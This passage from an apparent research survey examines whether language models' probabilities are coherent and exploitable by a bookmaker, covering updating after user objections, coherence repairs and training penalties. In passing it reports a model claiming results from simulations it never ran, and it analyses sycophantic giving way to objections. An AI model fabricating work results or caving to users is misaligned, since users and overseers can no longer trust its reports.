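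An average gap also does not show whether the bookmaker could have known the direction of each error in advance. If he could not, he can expect to profit by trading at the model's new prices but cannot guarantee it, just as when he trades with agents who update at random.

All of this assumes that the model will trade at the probabilities it states. Pal and colleagues found that, in a betting market, models often did not bet in the direction of their own beliefs. A bookmaker facing such a model would have to work from the bets it accepts instead of the probabilities it states. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), however, develops a test of whether beliefs help to predict a model's actions when the state of the world is uncertain, and reports that stated probabilities are relatively good measurements of belief, especially for highly capable models. Stated probabilities therefore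 seem to predict some models' bets better than others'.

Filbry and colleagues used two games to examine whether extra computation closes the gap between stated and correct posteriors. In a version of Twenty Questions, a model had to identify an animal by asking yes-or-no questions, and gave probabilities for the candidates as it went along. In ProteinWorld, a model had to identify a fictional protein from up to six experiments. The prompt supplied the prior probabilities of eight classes of protein and a full description of how each class behaves in each experiment, so the correct posterior did not depend on the model's own estimates.

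Five models played both games without being able to reason before answering. After only a few experiments, their probabilities were far from the correct ones. By the end, they gave the true answer at least 0.30 less probability than an ideal Bayesian player would have. The newer models often identified the most likely protein but gave it too much or too little probability, while the weaker ones did no better than guessing.

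Three of the models could also reason at length before answering. When they did, their answers were almost exact in the simple version of ProteinWorld, where a formula gives the posterior. Gemma 4 31B was as good as the ideal player at identifying the proteins. The remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes, and the models typically rechecked correct results for thousands of words. In Twenty Questions, reasoning helped every model, and Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

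The results for Twenty Questions are harder to interpret, because the reference posterior came from the model's own judgements of how likely each answer was for each animal. Small errors in these judgements multiply. If ten successive likelihoods for one animal are each 10% too high, their product is about 2.6 times the correct value. The list of candidate animals also changed during the game, and Bayes' rule does not specify what probability to give a newly added animal.

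In the hard version of ProteinWorld, no formula gives the posterior, so it must be approximated by simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for simulation without prompting, but when it could not run code, it either made crude approximations or reported results from simulations it had not run. With access to Python, it wrote a working simulation, and its errors almost disappeared.

Filbry and colleagues construct their Dutch books from simultaneous bets. But a diachronic one would follow from their ProteinWorld results if a model accepted the supplied probabilities as its own betting prices and then made a repeatable error. The bookmaker could find such errors by running copies of the model beforehand. He would find almost nothing to exploit in the simple version with reasoning switched on, or in the hard version with code. In both versions, however, the models are given the relevant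 probabilities and asked for a posterior. They can evidently do the calculation when asked, but this does not establish that they update the same way in an ordinary conversation, where the new information may be only a user's doubt.

### When a user objects

Suppose a model states that a certain team won an old cup final and gives this answer a probability of 0.8. Whenever a user replies "I don't think that's right", the probability drops to 0.6. A bookmaker sells the model a ticket on its answer, types the objection, and buys the ticket back.

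| Model's payoff | Answer right | Answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Before the objection: ticket bought for 0.80 | +0.20 | −0.80 |
| After the objection: ticket sold for 0.60 | −0.40 | +0.60 |
| Total | −0.20 | −0.20 |

The model loses 0.20 in either case. Unlike Lewis's bookmaker, this one decides whether the news arrives, so he needs no side bet and keeps the full 0.20. He can profit even if the model doesn't lower its probability every time. If it drops to 0.6 nine times in ten and otherwise stays at 0.8, he breaks even the tenth time and makes 0.18 on average. He could lose money only if the objection sometimes raised the model's price.

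Pal and colleagues report that models were moderately inconsistent in how they responded to such challenges. That result does not establish a reliable drop of any particular size, so the bookmaker would have to measure the drop for the model in question. The Martingale Score cannot replace this measurement. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that became notorious for agreeing with its users, and later withdrew it. In a brief test by He and colleagues, its slope on the forum questions was 0.070, against 0.067 for the version they tested later, although the two tests used different prompts. No user objected to anything in either test, so one would not expect the score to show how readily the model gave way.

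Lowering a probability after an objection can be reasonable, because people object more often to wrong answers than to right ones. Suppose users object to 30% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones, and a model starts with a probability of 0.8 that its answer is right. Conditionalization lowers that probability to 0.6 if the user objects and raises it to about 0.93 if the user doesn't.

| | Answer right | Answer wrong | New probability that it is right |
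|---|---|---|---|
| User objects | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| User does not object | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.93 |

A drop from 0.8 to 0.6 is right for users like these. But the model should also raise its probability to 0.93 when a user has read its answer and not objected. If it stays at 0.8 instead, its future probability averages 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.72, which is below its present 0.8. A test that includes only objections would miss this, since a model that gives way to criticism can look open-minded. Experimenters should therefore also record the model's probability after a user accepts the answer.

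The bookmaker, by contrast, objects to every answer he has sold a ticket on. His objection carries no information about the cup final, so someone who knew his habits would stay at 0.8. A model that conditionalizes on his objection as if he were an ordinary user still loses 0.20 to him. Under the model's probabilities, there was a 60% chance that he would not object, and he would then have had to pay 0.93 for a ticket he had sold for 0.80. Like the football agent's brother, he wins only because he has private knowledge, in this case of what he is going to type.

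One can test whether the model is at fault by removing the bookmaker's advantage in information. Suppose the user announces at the start that he will object to whatever answer the model gives. The objection is then certain whether the answer is right or wrong, so it provides no evidence about the answer. If the model still lowers its probability from 0.8 to 0.6, it has set two prices for the same ticket without evidence to justify the change. Provided it does so reliably, this is a true diachronic Dutch book, and the bookmaker needs no information that the model lacks.

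Without such an announcement, one has to estimate how strong an objection is as evidence. *BASIL* (2025) offers a framework for studying sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with its user, by comparing the model's posteriors with those that Bayes' rule gives from its own priors. To apply this to a bare objection, an experimenter could ask the model how often users object to right answers and how often to wrong ones. Answers of 30% and 80% would justify a drop from 0.8 to 0.6. If the two rates were equal, no drop would be justified.

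What the user says matters too. "I have the match report here, and the other side won" is much stronger evidence than "are you sure?", unless the user has a reason to lie, as a bookmaker with an open bet does. Repetition usually adds little, because someone who has objected once will probably object again whether or not the answer is right. If the model treated each repetition as a new opinion from another ordinary user, three objections would lower its probability from 0.8 to 0.6, then to 0.36, and finally to about 0.17, and the bookmaker would make 0.63.

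## Whether removing exploitability improves the beliefs

If the model in the cup final example learned to ignore the bookmaker's objections, it would stop losing money to him, but its answer about the final would be no more likely to be right. If exploitability is only a symptom of bad beliefs, removing it may not improve them. Researchers have compared coherence with accuracy across many models, and have also made individual models more coherent and measured the effect on accuracy.

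### Coherent models tend to be accurate

Andrews and Sarkar also checked their 15 models' stock forecasts against the actual returns, using the Brier score (the average squared error of the stated probabilities, so lower is better). The models with more coherent answers were generally more accurate. The rank correlation between the bookmaker's profit and the Brier score was 0.91, where 1 would mean that both measures put the models in the same order. The profits differed by a factor of about 100, but the Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Some of the models may have seen the actual returns in training, which would make them look more accurate than they are.

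Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, found a weaker link on questions about real events. They tested whether models from 2024, all since superseded, followed ten rules of probability. Their bookmaker trades with an automated market whose prices respond to each trade, so he profits more from the same gap when the probabilities are near 0 and 1. If a model gives an event and its negation probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, he makes 0.010. If it gives them 0.89 and 0.01, he makes 0.057, although both pairs miss a total of 1 by 0.1. The table gives the correlation between this profit and the Brier score for four of the rules and for all ten together.

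| Rule | Prediction-market questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| P(A) + P(not-A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrases get the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| P(A) is the weighted average of P(A given B) and P(A given not-B) | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten rules | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The averaging rule is the closest of these to the martingale property, but it is a poor predictor of accuracy here. This result is unstable, since the rule's correlations were 0.77 and 0.06 with another measure of violations that Paleka and colleagues tried. A forecaster who answers 0.5 to everything obeys the last three rules in the table but breaks the first, because 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5. This may partly explain why the first rule predicts accuracy better.

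A correlation across models does not show that making one model more coherent would make it more accurate. A stronger model may both know more about the world and keep its answers more consistent. If so, forcing a weaker model's answers to add up would not give it the missing knowledge. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge this explanation. They also report that the models' error rates on a general exam correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 for the prediction-market questions and 0.38 for the news questions, not far below the correlations for all ten rules.

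### The nearest coherent credences

One kind of repair does guarantee an improvement. Write an agent's credences as a list q, and let π be the coherent list closest to it, measured by the sum of the squared differences. Let w be the list of truth values in some outcome, with 1 for each true proposition and 0 for each false one. Then, in every possible outcome,

|π − w|² ≤ |q − w|² − |q − π|²,

where |a − b|² is the sum of the squared differences between two lists. Moving from q to π therefore lowers the total squared error by at least the squared distance moved, whatever happens. Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, credits the result to Predd and colleagues (2009), who proved it for a wider class of scores.

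The proof uses the triangle with corners q, π and w. The truth values w in any outcome form a coherent list, and any mixture of two coherent lists is coherent, so every point on the straight line from π to w is coherent. If the angle at π were less than 90 degrees, a point a small step from π towards w would be closer to q, and π would not be the nearest coherent list. The angle is therefore at least 90 degrees, so the square of the side from q to w is at least the sum of the squares of the other two sides.

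The gain in accuracy can be tiny. In the stock example, each of the three stated probabilities was 0.0111 away from its nearest coherent value, so correcting them lowers the total squared error by 3 × 0.0111², or about 0.0004. If the return falls between 0 and 1, for example, the error drops from 0.5739 to 0.5735.

The theorem also indicates how much of the difference in accuracy between Andrews and Sarkar's models could come directly from incoherence. Mistral Small 3.2 was the least coherent model, with an average profit of about 0.2. The repair would improve its Brier score by at least 0.2²/14, or about 0.003, while the scores of the most and least accurate models differed by 0.019. For a set of answers with a profit of 0.002, the average for GPT-OSS-120B, the guaranteed improvement is at most 0.000004.

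Removing exploitability reduces the total error across all the answers, but it can make individual answers worse. The following football example is adapted from a predictor that Kato describes. A forecaster always knows whether the home team will win, so she gives a home win a probability of 1 or 0. But she gives "no home win" a probability of 0.5 every time. If home teams win half their matches, both sets of answers are calibrated, meaning that events she gives a certain probability happen with that frequency. Her answers are still incoherent, because the two probabilities for each match don't add up to 1. The repair changes 1 and 0.5 to 0.75 and 0.25, and 0 and 0.5 to 0.25 and 0.75. Her total squared error for each match falls from 0.25 to 0.125. However, the home wins she used to predict with certainty now get only 0.75, and neither set of answers is calibrated any more. The repair spreads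 the correction over both answers because it can't identify the faulty one from the probabilities alone.

Incoherence can nevertheless prove that a forecaster is miscalibrated before the outcomes are known. If all her answers are calibrated, her average probabilities equal the frequencies of the events, and frequencies are always coherent. Kato cites a commercial model whose probabilities for three mutually exclusive labels added up to 1.14 on average, so they cannot all have been calibrated. Kato uses this kind of reasoning to calculate a minimum for the calibration error. In tests of four predictors on two data sets, the minimum ranged from 0.029 to 0.194 across the seven combinations that Kato tested in full. A minimum of zero does not show that a forecaster is calibrated. The supporter who is certain of a win at 0–3 down would get zero, and the repair would leave her credences unchanged.

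The guarantee also depends on using a distance measure that matches the score. *Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement* (2025) shows that a single repair can guarantee an improvement for a whole family of distance measures only under restrictive conditions.

### Adjusting a model's forecasts

Paleka and colleagues tried to improve a forecaster by removing arbitrage from its answers. Their program, ArbitrageForecaster, prompts a model with the original question and related ones, such as its negation. It then finds the coherent probabilities that would give a bookmaker the largest guaranteed profit from the answers, and returns the one for the original question. It can also repeat the procedure on the adjusted answers. With GPT-4o mini as the forecaster, the program made the answers more consistent with the rule it enforced. Paleka and colleagues saw no reliable improvement in accuracy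 or in consistency with other rules, though the cost limited them to testing a few versions of the program.

The theorem does not imply that this will work, because the program returns only the adjusted answer to the original question, which may be worse even if the whole set is better. The returned answers may also be incoherent with each other. Suppose a model gives 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a paraphrase of it and 0.7 to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. Adjusting the first two together produces about 0.55 for the original question, while adjusting the second and third together produces about 0.65 for the first paraphrase, although the two questions mean the same thing.

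Dragonevskiy moved a 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers to the nearest coherent ones, with mixed results. Accuracy rose from 52.7% to 61.2% on questions that paired a statement with its negation, but fell from 50.0% to 46.8% on questions that paired two versions of the same statement. The fall is consistent with the theorem, because an adjustment can reduce the total squared error and still make a correct answer incorrect by moving a probability to the wrong side of 0.5.

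### Training against a bookmaker

In the same unreviewed preprint, Dragonevskiy trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model instead of correcting its answers afterwards. The training used factual questions and added a penalty equal to the profit a bookmaker could make by betting on a statement and its negation, or on the same statement in two question formats. On new statements, the median profit from bets on a statement and its negation was 0.003 per unit staked, compared with 0.331 for a model trained only on the factual questions.

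But two of the four runs collapsed. Some of the resulting models gave every statement a probability of about 0.5, and others gave extreme probabilities that were consistent with one another but bore little relation to the truth. Neither kind gives the bookmaker much to exploit. Dragonevskiy had predicted this failure because the penalty rewards agreement between answers, regardless of whether those answers are accurate.

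A second experiment added a calibration term, the squared error on statements whose truth was known. Eight of ten runs met the stability criteria, and one of the other two narrowly missed them. In these runs, Dragonevskiy also reduced the weight of the bookmaker's penalty, compared versions of each model from several points in training, and kept the best. Four runs with the original weight also did well, so the smaller penalty does not explain the improvement, but choosing the best version may have helped. A later experiment removed the bookmaker and kept the calibration term.

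| Bookmaker's profit per unit staked | Negations (median) | Two formats (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.237 | 0.097 |
| Trained on facts only | 0.282 | 0.116 |
| Facts and calibration term | 0.118 | 0.137 |
| Facts, calibration term and bookmaker | 0.0015 | 0.041 |

Accuracy barely changed. Models trained with both extra terms answered 84.8% of new factual questions correctly, compared with 83.2% for those trained only on the facts, and results within each group varied by about three percentage points between runs. So the median profit from negations fell by a factor of nearly 200 without a clear gain or a measurable loss in knowledge. For another model, Phi-3.5-mini, accuracy was 82.2% with both terms and 77.6% with neither. The calibration term might account for this gain, because it gives the model information about which statements are true.

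The training's benefits extended beyond the phrase it used. When Dragonevskiy tested Phi-3.5-mini with a negation phrase it had not seen in training, the bookmaker's profit was 0.005, well above the near-zero profit for the familiar phrase but far below the 0.126 for models trained only on the facts. The 1.5-billion-parameter model also became more coherent on a kind of inference about the same relations that it had not been trained on, such as concluding that A is taller than C because A is taller than B and B is taller than C.

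The measure was least informative for a model with 7 billion parameters. Even before this training, the bookmaker's median profit within a single question format was almost zero, but the model was nearly certain about almost everything. For every kind of question, the model's confidence was equivalent to a probability above about 0.94 or below 0.06 on at least nine in ten items. Some of the questions were about invented people and things, for which Dragonevskiy considers 0.5 the honest answer. The low profit therefore partly reflects unjustified certainty, and a developer who saw only the profit would have taken it for an improvement.

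In the 2026 workshop paper *Rethinking LLM Confidence*, Matta, Naphade and Zou also train a model with a penalty for exploitability. They report that this makes the model more coherent than training on Brier scores does, including on questions unlike those in training. Because the penalty rewards coherence, this result doesn't show whether the model's beliefs became more accurate. They also found that common ways of reducing calibration error left violations of coherence unchanged. Calibration and coherence can apparently each improve without the other.

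*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes penalizing a model during training by the bookmaker's largest profit, computed with a linear program. Testing only selected rules can miss violations that this program would find. A second model could search for questions that expose new violations, and each set of questions could include several wordings of the same question. Andrews also suggests giving the model a single role within each set, since answers given in different roles need not agree. He does not expect the penalty to be enough by itself, because the answers could fit a terrible probability function.

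Improving a model's forecasts may also make it more coherent. Andrews, Chandak and colleagues (2025) trained a model with rewards based on how its forecasts turned out. It then committed fewer violations on Paleka and colleagues' tests, although the training did not target them. One would expect this if incoherence were partly a symptom of poor forecasting.

### Repairing an updating rule

Almost all of these repairs apply to credences at a single time, so they would not help the football agent. Her credences are coherent on both Friday and Saturday, so moving each day's credences to the nearest coherent ones changes nothing, and she still loses 0.05. Calibration at one time does not guarantee sensible updating either. *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (2025) reports that when users challenged them, models changed answers they were highly confident in and kept answers they had little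 confidence in. Some stronger and better-calibrated models were less consistent in such tests than smaller ones.

Repairing an agent's updating requires changing how her credences before the news relate to those after it. Her guaranteed loss is (c − r) × p, where c is her Friday credence in a home win given a fit striker, r is the credence she plans to adopt if he is fit, and p is her credence that he is fit. Training that penalized this loss could remove it by raising r from 0.5 to 0.6 or lowering c from 0.6 to 0.5. But if the team wins half its matches with a fit striker, raising r would increase her expected squared error on Saturday from 0.25 to 0.26. Training could also reduce the loss by lowering p. If she became 90% sure that the striker was unfit, her loss would fall to 0.01 with no change in how she responds to the news. Penalizing the gap between c and r directly would prevent this,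 but it still wouldn't determine which of the two is right.

Training a model to satisfy the martingale property is no safer. Kim and colleagues reduced drift by further training, but a model that never changed its probabilities would also have no drift. If its conditional credences also equaled its unconditional ones, no bookmaker could exploit it over time. A penalty for exploitability could therefore teach a model to ignore evidence, much as it taught some of Dragonevskiy's models to answer 0.5.

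To prevent this, the training has to reward probabilities for being accurate after the news as well as for being consistent. One could copy a saved conversation, give each copy a different piece of news, and score the new probabilities against what happened. One could also supply the correct posteriors from outside. Andrews reports that Qiu and colleagues trained language models on the predictions of a Bayesian model, and that the resulting improvement in the models' probabilistic reasoning carried over to new tasks.

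The news in such training would have to vary in how much it reveals. A model trained only on empty objections such as "are you sure?" could learn to keep its probability at 0.8 whatever the user says, even when the user has the match report.
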